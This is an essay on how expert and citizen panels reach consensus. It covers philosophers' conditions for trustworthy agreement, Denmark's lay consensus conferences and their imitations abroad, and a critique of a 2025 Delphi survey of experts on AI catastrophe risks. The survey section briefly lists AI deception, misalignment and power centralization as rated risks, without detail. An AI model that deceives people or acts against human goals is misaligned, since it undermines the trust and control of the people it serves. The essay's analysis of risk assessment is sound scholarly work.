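Vague wording can make a group seem to meet the first of Miller's three conditions, shared standards and concepts. His example is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. The delegates could all sign a text partly because terms such as "women's empowerment" and "family planning" were open to several interpretations.

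Experts can reach a consensus, however, without sharing every interpretation. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about the nature of reality, but they use the same mathematics and expect the same experimental results. Miller would limit their consensus to the mathematics and predictions they share. The same rule would let AI researchers who define AGI differently make a joint statement about what a system can do, if they leave out that term.

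Miller uses an imaginary case to explain why he requires social diversity as well as evidence that seems to point the same way. Several kinds of studies all find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies turn out to have paid for all of them. The evidence still appears to line up, but the companies' money is now a better explanation of the agreement.

Even a varied group can be wrong, with different members misled for different reasons. The old consensus on ulcers lasted partly because an influential paper seemed to have refuted the bacterial theory, because physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and because drug companies earned more from long-term treatment than from a single course of antibiotics. Miller therefore claims only that his conditions make knowledge the more likely explanation of a consensus.

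Stegenga and Miller disagree somewhat about diversity. Stegenga wants a panel just diverse enough to bring in all the evidence and assess it properly, because extra members make constraint harder to achieve. Miller thinks diversity is a reason to trust an agreement even once the panel has the evidence. Miller has the better argument if outsiders are to rely on the result, since they have less reason to believe a panel that reaches agreement by leaving people out.

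### If the panel's task is to report disagreement

Most of these arguments assume that a panel has to settle the scientific question, but its task could instead be to report accurately what the experts think and why they disagree.

Stegenga's problem about accuracy then becomes much easier. Nobody in 1956 knew the true danger of radiation, but anyone with the panelists' estimates could have seen that the published report misdescribed them. Organizers can allow for this check by collecting private written answers before the panel starts drafting. The check shows only whether the report reflects the panelists' views. To learn whether it also reflects other experts' views, organizers would need a second panel or a wider survey.

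Solomon's dilemma also becomes much weaker, because a panel can describe a dispute before there is enough evidence to settle it, and officials will still want to know if the dispute is over. Her question about cheaper methods remains, since a survey can count opinions for less money than a conference and without pressure from colleagues. A meeting is worth the extra money when it reveals why people disagree, for example because two doctors mean different things by "airborne". It doesn't have to bring their views closer together, and later discussions among AI forecasters mostly did not.

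A panel that reports disagreement does not need Stegenga's limit on diversity, since extra positions do not spoil its report. But its organizers must now decide whose dissent to include. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, including a respected molecular biologist and a Nobel laureate in chemistry, neither of whom did research on AIDS. A panel would mislead readers about the state of the field if it gave these scientists half the pages or if it claimed unanimity. It would do better to report how many people in each relevant specialty hold each view and what evidence they offer.

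Changing a panel's task does not reduce the pressure to look united. A chairman like Weaver could still urge the panelists to sound certain, and NIH's panels hardly ever published minority opinions, though they were free to. The Canadian organizers were more open, but they paraphrased the discussion without naming speakers and wrote only that "most participants" agreed, so readers of their summary cannot tell how many people dissented or whether the dissenters all came from one profession.

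Beatty and Alfred Moore propose that a group should adopt a position only if its members agree that the discussion was good enough to justify doing so. Outsiders would then know that the minority had received a fair hearing. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel reply that this is too much to ask of members who have not been persuaded. A panel that reports disagreement can ask less of its members, because each side has to confirm only that the report describes its own position correctly. The geneticists with the highest and lowest estimates could both have done that in 1956.

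## The Danish consensus conference and its copies abroad

In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised Parliament, asked a panel of ordinary citizens to judge the use of gene technology in industry and agriculture. This experiment grew into the participatory consensus conference, in which citizens choose the questions, hear experts answer them in public and write a joint statement. The experts may correct the statement's facts but not its opinions. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) counts at least 50 such conferences in 16 countries.

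### From doctors to citizens

Danish doctors had tried the American medical format first. In November 1983 the Danish Medical Research Council and the Danish Hospital Institute held a consensus development conference on the early detection of breast cancer. According to Jorgensen's *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark*, one of their aims was to find out whether the method suited a country without a long tradition of public hearings. They put journalists, politicians and patient representatives on the panel with the doctors and academics.

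At the first conference, the experts favored mammography screening for women in general, but the mixed panel found no evidence that it was effective and did not recommend it. When Jorgensen wrote, about six years later, Denmark still had no general screening program, although Sweden did. Jorgensen believed the conferences had some influence on such decisions but admitted that nobody had formally evaluated them.

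Parliament set up the Board of Technology in the mid-1980s because the public was worried about nuclear energy and other technologies. Lars Klüver, who managed the Board's first conference, recalls in Visscher (2012), *How to involve ordinary citizens in complex political decisions*, that the idea of inviting complete novices came up over beers one Friday and that everyone still liked it after the weekend. Lawmakers later wrote the approach into the Board's charter, a 1995 act that let the Board choose its own methods but required it to emphasize those that involve members of the public directly. The act is reprinted in the bill that repealed it, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012).

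The Board looked for topics on which people's attitudes were still unsettled, whereas NIH had tried to avoid value judgments. Citizens have no special ability to predict whether a gene will spread from a crop to a weed, but they are as entitled as any biologist to judge how much risk is worth taking for cheaper food.

| | NIH conferences | Danish medical conferences | Danish citizens' conferences |
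|---|---|---|---|
| Who sat on the panel | Researchers, doctors, statisticians and a few members of the public | Doctors, academics, journalists, politicians and patient representatives | Citizens without expertise in the subject |
| Who wrote the questions | Planning committee | Planning committee | The panel |
| Who chose the speakers | Planning committee | Planning committee | The panel, from a list of suggestions |
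| What others could change in the draft | The panel considered any objection | Factual errors only | Factual errors only |

### How a conference runs

The Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference* reproduces the Board's own account of the procedure. The Board invited a random sample of adults, for example 1,000, to apply for a panel. It chose about 14 of those who wanted to take part, mixing ages, sexes, education, occupations and regions as widely as possible. In 1995 Richard Sclove, an American campaigner for the format, described an earlier method for the Context Institute, in which the Board advertised for volunteers in newspapers and asked them to write a letter about themselves. It excluded anyone with significant knowledge of the topic or a particular interest in it.

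A planning committee of about six to eight experts approved the briefing material, which a science journalist often wrote, and suggested speakers (Blok 2007, *Experts on public trial*). Over two weekends, the citizens studied the subject, got to know one another, wrote the questions for the conference and chose speakers from the committee's suggestions. This gave them more control than NIH's panels had, although they were unlikely to pick an expert the committee had not suggested.

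A facilitator, who was not supposed to be an expert on the subject either, helped the citizens work together. On the first day of the conference, 12 to 15 experts answered the questions in talks on topics such as the economics, biology, law and ethics of the technology. The next morning the citizens pressed individual experts for more detail, and the audience could ask questions too. The citizens spent the rest of the day writing. Late in the evening they discussed a first draft, and small groups then refined the answers.

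The panel tried to find wording everyone could accept. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026) stresses that agreement in this model comes from discussion, not bargaining or a majority vote. On the third day the citizens presented their statement to the experts, the audience and the press. The Board then sent it to members of Parliament together with the experts' papers.

The rule that experts may correct only facts works best if the statement separates facts from opinions. If the citizens write that a modified crop is "unsafe", a biologist may see a factual error, because trials have found no harm, while the citizens mean that the remaining risk is not worth taking. If they instead write one sentence about the size of the risk and another about whether to accept it, the biologist may correct only the first.

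Hendriks describes a version in which the public conference lasts four days, so each citizen spends eight days in total over about three months. Some organizers let speakers reply to the finished statement, after which the citizens could revise it.

### What the conferences changed

The Board held 22 conferences between 1987 and 2002, on subjects including food irradiation, infertility, electronic surveillance and road pricing. Accounts of the format often credit the first conference with Parliament's decision not to fund gene technology projects on animals under its first national biotechnology research program. The panel may well have influenced that decision, but Parliament also had other sources of advice. Hendriks points out that when other advisers recommend the same policy as the citizens, it is hard to tell whose recommendation mattered more.

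In September 1992 the Board held a conference on transgenic animals, which carry foreign genes inserted by scientists. Skovgaard (1992), in *Consensus conference on technological animals 23-25 September 1992*, covered the economics on behalf of the Danish farmers' unions. The citizens judged different uses of the technology separately. They thought it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets but ethical to use the same methods to develop a treatment for human cancer. Sclove writes that their conclusions influenced later legislation, though he does not say which provisions. Legislators could at least use an answer in this form, because a law can treat pets and medical research differently.

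The Board cites a ban on genetic testing by employers and insurers as an example of its influence. At its 1999 conference on genetically modified food, fourteen citizens rejected a complete ban but wanted strict controls, full information for consumers and measures against monopolies. They also wanted more public money for research, so that regulators would know as much as manufacturers. Gakhal and Chen (2020), in *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods*, found no information on whether any of these recommendations became policy.

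The most direct study of the conferences' influence is Joss (1998), *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*. Joss surveyed members of the Danish Parliament by post, interviewed some in depth and reported a representative poll on whether the public knew about the conferences. He concluded that such conferences should help elected institutions assess technology rather than take over the task, and that they are more likely to be effective in a country with a strong and articulate civil society. Surveys like this can establish whether politicians knew of the conferences and valued them, but not how they would have voted if no conference had taken place.

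Members of Parliament did not have to consider the citizens' recommendations, although people abroad often assumed they did. The Board's advantage was its regular contact with members and their committees. Hendriks reports that some conferences led to new or amended laws through this contact, while others had little or no direct effect. The conferences were better at stimulating public debate, through the press and local meetings on the same subjects.

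### Economists before a lay panel

In May 2003 the Board asked a panel of citizens to assess environmental economics as a policy tool. The government had promised "more environment for money" and had set up an institute to weigh the costs and benefits of environmental measures. Its director was Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician well known for his disputes with environmentalists. Blok attended the conference, analyzed its documents and interviewed the coordinator. Nine of the 19 experts had trained as economists. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, an environmental sociologist and representatives of a conservation group and the national ethics council.

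The economists had to explain the discount rate, which they use to compare future costs and benefits with present ones. At an annual rate *r*, damage worth *D* that occurs *t* years from now counts today as

*D* / (1 + *r*)^*t*.

Suppose pollution will cause damage worth 1 million kroner in 50 years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that damage counts as about 228,000 kroner today, and at 6 percent, about 54,000. Spending 100,000 kroner now to prevent it is therefore worthwhile only at the lower rate.

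The right discount rate depends partly on facts, such as what the money could earn if the government invested it elsewhere. It may also depend on how much people alive today should care about people who will be alive in 50 years, which is a question of values. Blok reports that the economists discussed the rate in purely scientific terms. The sociologist then proposed setting it at zero, so that damage counts the same whenever it happens, knowing that this would undermine the economists' whole method. In the debate that followed, the economists revealed how much they disagreed among themselves.

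The citizens included this disagreement in their statement. They worried that analysts working in a closed circle could manipulate the results, and they wanted economists to agree on a rate so that outsiders could follow the calculations. They could see the danger without knowing the correct rate. A similar question could come up in a hearing on AI risk if experts presented the weight they gave to an unlikely catastrophe as part of the technical analysis.

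Economists also estimate what nature is worth by asking people how much they would pay to protect it. The citizens objected that this treats people too much as consumers. Someone might be unwilling to pay much to protect a remote marsh and still think, as a citizen, that the country should preserve it. The sociologist had made this argument too, and parts of her talk reappeared almost word for word in the citizens' statement.

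The panel accepted environmental economics as a practical tool, but with conditions. It said that economists should always state their uncertainties, and that experts from fields such as sociology, psychology and medicine should help design and review the studies. It also said that politicians should set the goals and not leave the ethics to economists. The economists had hoped for a warmer reception. One had told the panel that any number was better than none if the environment was to count in decisions, and several had blamed the uncertainties on natural scientists.

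The citizens exposed these assumptions with the help of expert critics. Their list of questions separated the scientific topics from "ethics and culture", so economists mostly answered the technical questions and other experts the ethical ones. The ethics council's representative made little impression, in Blok's judgment. The sociologist and one of the natural scientists did much better because they knew enough about the economists' methods to criticize them in detail. The lay panel provided an audience to whom the economists had to justify their method in public, with informed critics in the same room. An organizer who wants the same result has to invite such critics.

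No records exist of the citizens' private discussions, so Blok inferred from their statement which experts had persuaded them. He also acknowledges that he is not neutral about environmental economics. The coordinator told him that the citizens lost some respect for the economists, who seemed unable to listen to their concerns. Some economists complained that the citizens "would not listen".

Parliament's environmental policy group never discussed the citizens' statement, and the coordinator called this unusual and disappointing. Blok attributes it to the government's existing commitment to environmental economics.

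### How the Board lost its funding

On November 15, 2011, all the parties in the Danish Parliament agreed to add 300 million kroner to the country's research reserve, bringing it to 986 million. They financed the increase partly by ending the Board's grant, which was 10.5 million kroner that year. Three days later the heads of Europe's parliamentary technology assessment offices protested through their network, EPTA, in an open letter to members of the Danish Parliament. The letter credited the Board with a leading role in the field (EPTA, 2011). The government went ahead, and Parliament repealed the Board's act in 2012.

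The bill contains no criticism of the Board's work. Its stated purpose was to move money to research, and the annual saving of about 10 million kroner was roughly 1 percent of the new reserve. None of the parties made keeping the Board a condition of the deal when they needed money, although it had been a public body for a quarter of a century.

The Board carried on as a private foundation. A committee of the Danish Parliament welcomed future cooperation with it but committed no particular resources. According to EPTA's *Denmark*, the foundation merged in 2023 with another organization for public participation and took the name Democracy X in 2024. It still runs participatory projects, often with members of Parliament, but no longer has the legal standing that organizers abroad had envied.

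### Copies abroad

When a committee of the British House of Lords studied science and society in 2000, it visited only two foreign countries, the United States and Denmark. It described Denmark as a society that prefers consensus to confrontation. Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, trace this preference to a national idea of the common good. They argue that seeking consensus has helped Danes define themselves as a nation. This is a reason to doubt that another country would get the same results by copying the consensus conference.

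Britain had already tried the format in November 1994, when the Science Museum in London held a conference on plant biotechnology, funded by the public council that supports research in the field. Sixteen volunteers questioned experts and gave the technology qualified support. The organizers followed the Danish procedure fairly closely, but no parliamentary committees were waiting for the museum's report. The source of the money was also easy for critics to attack. One critic, Ian Barns, called his essay on the conference "Manufacturing Consensus?". Blok refers to it when he describes how the Danish panel of 2003 kept technical and ethical questions apart.

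The US National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008 adapted the format to a country too large for one panel. University researchers with federal science funding recruited 74 people at six sites to consider technologies that might enhance human abilities. Each group met in person for a weekend at the start and another at the end. In between, participants from all sites discussed the subject and questioned experts online. The groups used the same background material but wrote separate reports, so readers could compare their conclusions. On the whole, participants became more cautious about enhancement, and they tended to prioritize treating illness over enhancing healthy people. As in Britain, no legislature had asked for the advice.

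Both conferences fit a pattern that Hendriks found outside Denmark, where there was little evidence that the copies had substantially changed policy. Museums, universities, foundations and advocacy groups ran most of them, and many struggled to involve decision-makers. Some took place after the government had decided or the press had lost interest. Journalists sometimes wrote more about the novelty of asking ordinary people than about what those people said. Experts and officials rarely changed their minds on the issue, although some came to think better of lay citizens.

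France and Switzerland differed from this pattern because official bodies organized their conferences. In May 1998 the Swiss center for technology assessment held one on electricity and society, and a month later the French Parliament's technology assessment office held one on genetically modified crops and food. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* concludes that how democratic such a conference is depends heavily on how the organizers first frame the issue. An official sponsor can give citizens a better chance of being heard, but it can also decide what they discuss.

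The format changed more when campaigners took it to the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 2001 several nongovernmental organizations asked a jury of local farmers, many of them illiterate, to consider the government's plans for agricultural biotechnology. Visscher reports that a seed company's lobbyist told the farmers he had not come to answer their "stupid questions". After a week of hearings, the farmers advised the government to put the plans on hold, because they expected the plans to do little about malnutrition and to make them more dependent on fertilizers and pesticides. The state later quietly dropped the plans. P. V. Satheesh, who runs a local development organization and attended the hearings, believes the jury played an important part. There had also been a public outcry and critical press coverage, so the jury may have mattered mainly because opponents could cite its verdict.

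Hendriks estimates that a consensus conference costs between $70,000 and $200,000, depending on travel and accommodation, or $5,000 to about $14,000 per citizen for a panel of 14. Expert committees and parliamentary inquiries are a fairer comparison than opinion polls, which cost less but measure what people think before they have studied the subject. Hendriks knew of no study that had made that comparison.

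### Objections to lay panels

A panel of 14 people is too small to represent a country. If one Dane in ten holds a certain view, a random panel of that size has about a 23 percent chance of including nobody who holds it. The Board chose the Danish panels from people willing to give up several weekends, so they were not random samples either. After two weekends of study, the members also know far more about the topic than their neighbors do. The Open University asks its students on what grounds such people still count as "lay".

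Defenders reply that the panel is not a sample. Sclove argues that because the panel only gives advice, hearing from 15 varied citizens is better than hearing from none, which was the usual practice. This is a good answer as long as everyone treats the panel's statement as the considered opinion of 15 people, but not when a minister or a newspaper announces that "the public" has accepted a technology. The knowledge members gain is less of a problem, since the purpose is to learn what ordinary people think once they understand the issue.

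Sclove also suggests using several panels. Germany's planning cells, which the sociologist Peter Dienel devised in the early 1970s, work this way. In Bavaria, 425 people in 18 separate groups followed the same four-day program on consumer protection in 2001 and 2002. An organizer can check whether the groups reach similar conclusions, much as Shekelle and colleagues compared panels of doctors. Hendriks puts the cost of eight groups, or about 200 people, at $180,000 to $240,000, which is far less per person than a consensus conference. But the organizers choose the topics and speakers in advance and combine the groups' results themselves, so the citizens have much less control than in the Danish format.

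Many experts and officials doubt that lay people can understand the material. Hendriks interviewed more than 70 people involved in policy and found that some did not think nonexperts could contribute at all. Klüver, who ran the conferences and so is hardly neutral, says that scientists and companies usually start out skeptical but become less so as the process goes on. The panels' statements are better evidence of what lay people can understand. The 2003 panel understood why the choice of discount rate matters and asked for a sensible safeguard, and the 1992 panel distinguished between uses of one technology. Neither panel had to resolve a technical dispute that divided the experts, and nothing in the Danish record suggests that lay people could do so.

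The organizers' power over the framing is harder to answer. In 2003 the Board wanted to avoid a shouting match over environmental economics, so it asked about the method's strengths and weaknesses. Its briefing material opened by assuming that the method would become more influential. Citizens who start from that assumption will probably accept the method with reservations, although the panel was free to reject it. Blok does not accuse the Board of bias, and he notes that earlier panels on other subjects had reached similar verdicts. The Danish format gives citizens some protection, since they write the questions and an outside advisory committee can watch the organizers. In a New Jersey planning cell project on sewage sludge in the late 1980s, citizens came to distrust the outside organizers, rejected them and their facilitators, and wrote their own report.

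A fair list of speakers does not guarantee a fair hearing. Health Canada's guide to public involvement cites an evaluation of a Danish panel in which the process could not make up for public interest advocates who seemed unassertive. The sociologist of 2003 had the opposite effect because she performed so well. Organizers could reduce the influence of performance by asking every speaker to answer the same questions in writing, so that the citizens could compare the answers afterward.

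Critics also object to the search for agreement. Horst and Irwin say European governments widely expect public discussion to prevent controversy, and they warn that this can produce a false consensus. They quote Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne, who ask why agreement should be more useful to policymakers than a list of real disagreements. Sclove had conceded much of this in 1995. He sees the format's purpose as developing informed judgment, even if the report ends in a reasoned "dissensus". Blok goes further and thinks the conferences are most valuable for exposing disagreements among the experts.

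The procedure still pushes citizens toward a common text, which they write late at night, as NIH's panels did. Blok thinks the 2003 statement was probably a compromise. A private vote, printed with the text, would have shown whether all the citizens believed the "yes, but" or whether it was a compromise between supporters and opponents of the method.

The last common complaint is that politicians can ignore the result. Most defenders accept that politicians should be able to, because they were elected and the panel was not. But the Danish Parliament could ignore a statement without explaining why, as its environment group did in 2003. As in the mammography case, if the politicians had promised to explain in writing any departure from the statement, they would have kept the decision and their critics would have had specific reasons to dispute.

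## A Delphi study of 272 experts on AI risks

A Delphi study is an anonymous survey repeated over several rounds. Hundreds of experts can take part without meeting or agreeing, whereas a consensus conference has room for about 15 people, who have to agree on a text. Between September and November 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study of 272 experts on the harm AI might do by 2030. Saeri, Graham and colleagues published the results in June 2026 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

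On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe above 10 percent for 18 of 24 risks, assuming that companies and governments carried on as before. "Catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, but it could also mean $100 billion in losses, and at least one expert thought AI-assisted scams were already causing losses on that scale.

### Who took part

The researchers emailed people they found through conferences, publications and professional contacts, and asked participants to suggest colleagues. They also approached professional networks and posted a form where anyone could volunteer. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and most had both.

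The researchers approached 826 people through direct invitations and colleagues' suggestions, and 163 of them (20 percent) completed the survey. They have no response rate for people recruited through the form and the networks, because nobody knows how many saw the call. The participants came from 37 countries, but 79 percent of those with a recorded region were from Europe or North America. Nine worked for companies that build the most advanced AI models, and 12 worked for governments. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the data or the analysis.

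### How the experts rated severity

The 24 risks came from an MIT catalog that sorts more than 1,700 documented risks into categories such as discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and AI that pursues its own goals. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they distributed 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was. A guide gave examples of each level in ten areas, including these three:

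| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
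| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

The researchers summarized each set of points as a mean. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives the five levels 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points, so the mean severity is

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55.

Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Both scenarios are assumptions about how organizations and governments respond, rather than plain forecasts of what will happen by 2030.

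In September the experts gave their first ratings and could add their reasons. In October and again in November, they saw how the group had answered, along with the anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings. The survey software filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

### The main results

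Five risks had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

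"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent. Three are in the table, and the other two were environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent).

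The order of the top five means little, since their mean severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49. The count of 18 is also uncertain. It includes false information, whose interval extends below 10 percent, so another panel of similar experts might have left it out. Saeri and colleagues describe the 10 percent line as a reference point for comparison and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it.

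These figures are average probabilities, but they are easy to mistake for shares of people. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) makes this mistake in its headline, which continues "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". On the researchers' own website, MIT's *Delphi findings* also describes the bars on one chart as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", though the experts spread points over all five levels instead of choosing one.

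### A rule that two experts can overturn

The experts also used a five-point scale to rate how vulnerable seven groups and 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for addressing it. For these ratings, the researchers counted the experts as agreeing if at least 90 percent of ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60 percent were exactly on it.

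Suppose 50 experts rate how responsible governments are for a risk, and the median is 4:

| | Ratings of 2 | Ratings of 3 | Ratings of 4 | Ratings of 5 | Within one point | On the median | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 4 | 7 | 32 | 7 | 92% | 64% | Yes |
| Two experts move from 4 to 3 | 4 | 9 | 30 | 7 | 92% | 60% | No |
| Two experts move from 3 to 2 | 6 | 5 | 32 | 7 | 88% | 64% | No |

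Any cutoff will produce close cases like these, but a bigger problem is that the paper gives three versions of the rule. The methods section requires more than 60 percent of ratings on the median, a supplement requires more than 50 percent, and the chart captions mention only the 90 percent test. The panel in the second row fails the first version and passes the other two. Unlike RAND's disagreement rule, none of the versions tests for opposed camps, so a panel can fail either because it is split in two or because its ratings are scattered.

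For most risks, the experts agreed that AI users and other people affected by AI decisions are highly vulnerable, and that the developers of general-purpose AI are highly responsible. They also gave high responsibility ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The experts agreed much more often on extreme ratings than on moderate ones. They reached agreement on 81 percent of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14 percent of those described as "moderately vulnerable".

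Arithmetic may explain part of this difference. A median of 5, the top of the scale, requires at least half the experts to choose 5, which already comes close to meeting the second test. A median of 3 can occur even when few experts choose 3.

Some of the disagreement was about the word "responsible". The researchers defined it as a mixture of having a duty to act, being able to act, and contributing to the harm. One expert refused to rate regulators as highly responsible for fraud, arguing that this was like calling judges responsible for crimes. Someone who rated regulators highly might agree with this expert about their role, but be thinking of their duty to make others act. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, but they acknowledge that they did not ask about the three parts separately, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement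 would have disappeared if they had.

### Why severity had no agreement rule

Saeri and colleagues did not apply an agreement rule to severity, because each expert had given a whole distribution instead of a single rating. For example, an expert who put all 100 points on "substantial" and another who put 50 on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic" would both have a mean severity of 3. A rule based on the means would count them as agreeing, even though the first sees no chance of a catastrophe and the second sees an even chance.

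The researchers could still have set a rule for the catastrophic points alone, such as the share of experts within ten points of the median. The experts disagreed most sharply about how likely a catastrophe was, though their overall scores clustered around "substantial". They were especially divided on dangerous capabilities, power centralization, AI welfare and misalignment (AI acting against human goals), which have no historical record to base an estimate on.

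The published averages hide this disagreement, a risk the geneticists also ran when they averaged their estimates in 1956. The intervals don't show it either, because they estimate how much the mean would vary if the researchers drew other experts of the same kind. With a large panel, the interval can be narrow even when the experts disagree sharply.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

If the two thresholds for a catastrophe are equally bad, each death is equivalent to a loss of $100,000. Few people would accept that, and Saeri and colleagues concede that the examples at each level may not be equally bad. They suggest, for instance, that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. They say a better scale would require its own Delphi study.

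The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. The researchers raised it after experts who tested the survey objected that some damage already exceeded that amount. The change left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one panelist asked which level to choose for such losses.

The scale also leaves unclear whether a catastrophe is a single event or a total that builds up over five years. One panelist wrote that AI financial scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", presumably because $20 billion a year adds up to $100 billion over five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

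Experts who add up losses and experts who imagine a single disaster are answering different questions. Suppose 15 percent of a panel add up losses and give a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, while the other 85 percent imagine a single disaster and give 5 percent. The mean is about 18 percent, the same as the study's figure for power centralization, but nobody on this imaginary panel gave an estimate close to that. If the researchers had banned the word "catastrophic", as Chalmers recommends for disputed terms, they could have asked separately about a million deaths and about $100 billion in losses, and each answer would have been more useful to a government.

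The experts may also have differed over which harms to attribute to AI. During the survey, a panelist asked whether to count all the harm from an AI system or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. If a bank replaces a biased clerk with equally biased software, the harm counts only under the first method. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on an online forum, where a reader named Vasco Grilo raised a similar problem. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, and suggested that if they would barely change, AI might simply have become involved in dangers that existed anyway.

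News reports made the definition look stricter than it was. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens by reporting a 20 percent chance that, within five years, AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". The experts did not give a separate probability for deaths.

### Forecasts with a stricter threshold

In earlier forecasting tournaments, where a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, according to Saeri and colleagues. The Delphi panel's highest figure, 21.5 percent, is at least 60 times as large.

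The threshold alone could explain a gap of that size. Suppose the chance of at least *x* deaths is proportional to 1/*x*^*a*, where a larger *a* means very large disasters are rarer compared with smaller ones. Raising the threshold from 1 million deaths to 800 million then divides the chance by 800^*a*. If *a* is 0.5, a 20 percent chance falls by a factor of 28, to about 0.7 percent. If *a* is 1, it falls by a factor of 800, to 0.025 percent.

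This formula is only an illustration, and nobody knows what value of *a* would suit AI. But it shows that a person could, without contradiction, give 20 percent under one definition and a small fraction of 1 percent under the other. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the Delphi panelists were more pessimistic than the forecasters. Finding out would require asking both groups about the same event.

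Saeri and colleagues also report that their results are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". They cite a question on the website Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is a weak test, since forecasts of 2 percent and 20 percent would count as consistent.

### Vague mitigations and overlapping risks

The researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short. They worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of national income, would influence the experts' answers without meaning much to them. People who tested the survey took the phrase to mean realistic measures in the near future. But the researchers admit that the panelists may have imagined different policies, and the panelists' comments show that they did. For dangerous capabilities, one expert had in mind controls on computing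 power and mandatory tests before release. For misalignment, another expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress. For cyberattacks, a third thought the pragmatic measure was for all sides to have the same capabilities.

Under the scenario, the experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities were about ten percentage points lower. A minister can take this as a sign that experts think the danger can be reduced, but not as an estimate of what any particular law would achieve.

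The categories also overlap. Suppose two companies race to release a model, regulators fail to stop them, and a terrorist uses the model to make a biological weapon. Experts could count the deaths under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. According to the paper's supplement, the catalog was designed to keep its categories separate, but according to a footnote in the main text, dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap in practice.

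This makes it impossible to combine the 18 figures into one. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 percent, if they were independent, but only 10 percent if they were all the same event under different names. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer that at least one catastrophe is likely, because they did not ask the experts about that and the outcomes are probably related.

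The ratings for AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could be harmed, are hard to interpret because the experts rated different things. None of the ten areas of harm covered AI systems, so the researchers told the experts to adapt the human rights column. Some then rated harm to AI systems, while others rated the harm people might do by wrongly believing that AI is conscious. The researchers left these ratings out of their main charts and cautioned against reading the low scores as a sign that the issue is unimportant. But they included them in one of their headline findings, that all 24 risks had more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, when it would have been safer to limit the finding to the other 23.

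### Worried volunteers and small groups

People who volunteer for a long survey about AI risks are probably more worried about them than their peers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the experts rated only risks in their own subjects, which may be the risks that worry them most. They note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The researchers chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart requires knowledge that general forecasters lack.

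This is a good defense of the rankings but a weaker one of the percentages. An expert who knows how AI can help an attacker is better able to compare cyberattacks with fraud, but events that the expert considers 20 percent likely may not happen about 20 percent of the time. The researchers acknowledge this by describing the figures as summaries of belief, not "calibrated real-world frequencies". They could investigate self-selection by comparing the people they invited with those who volunteered.

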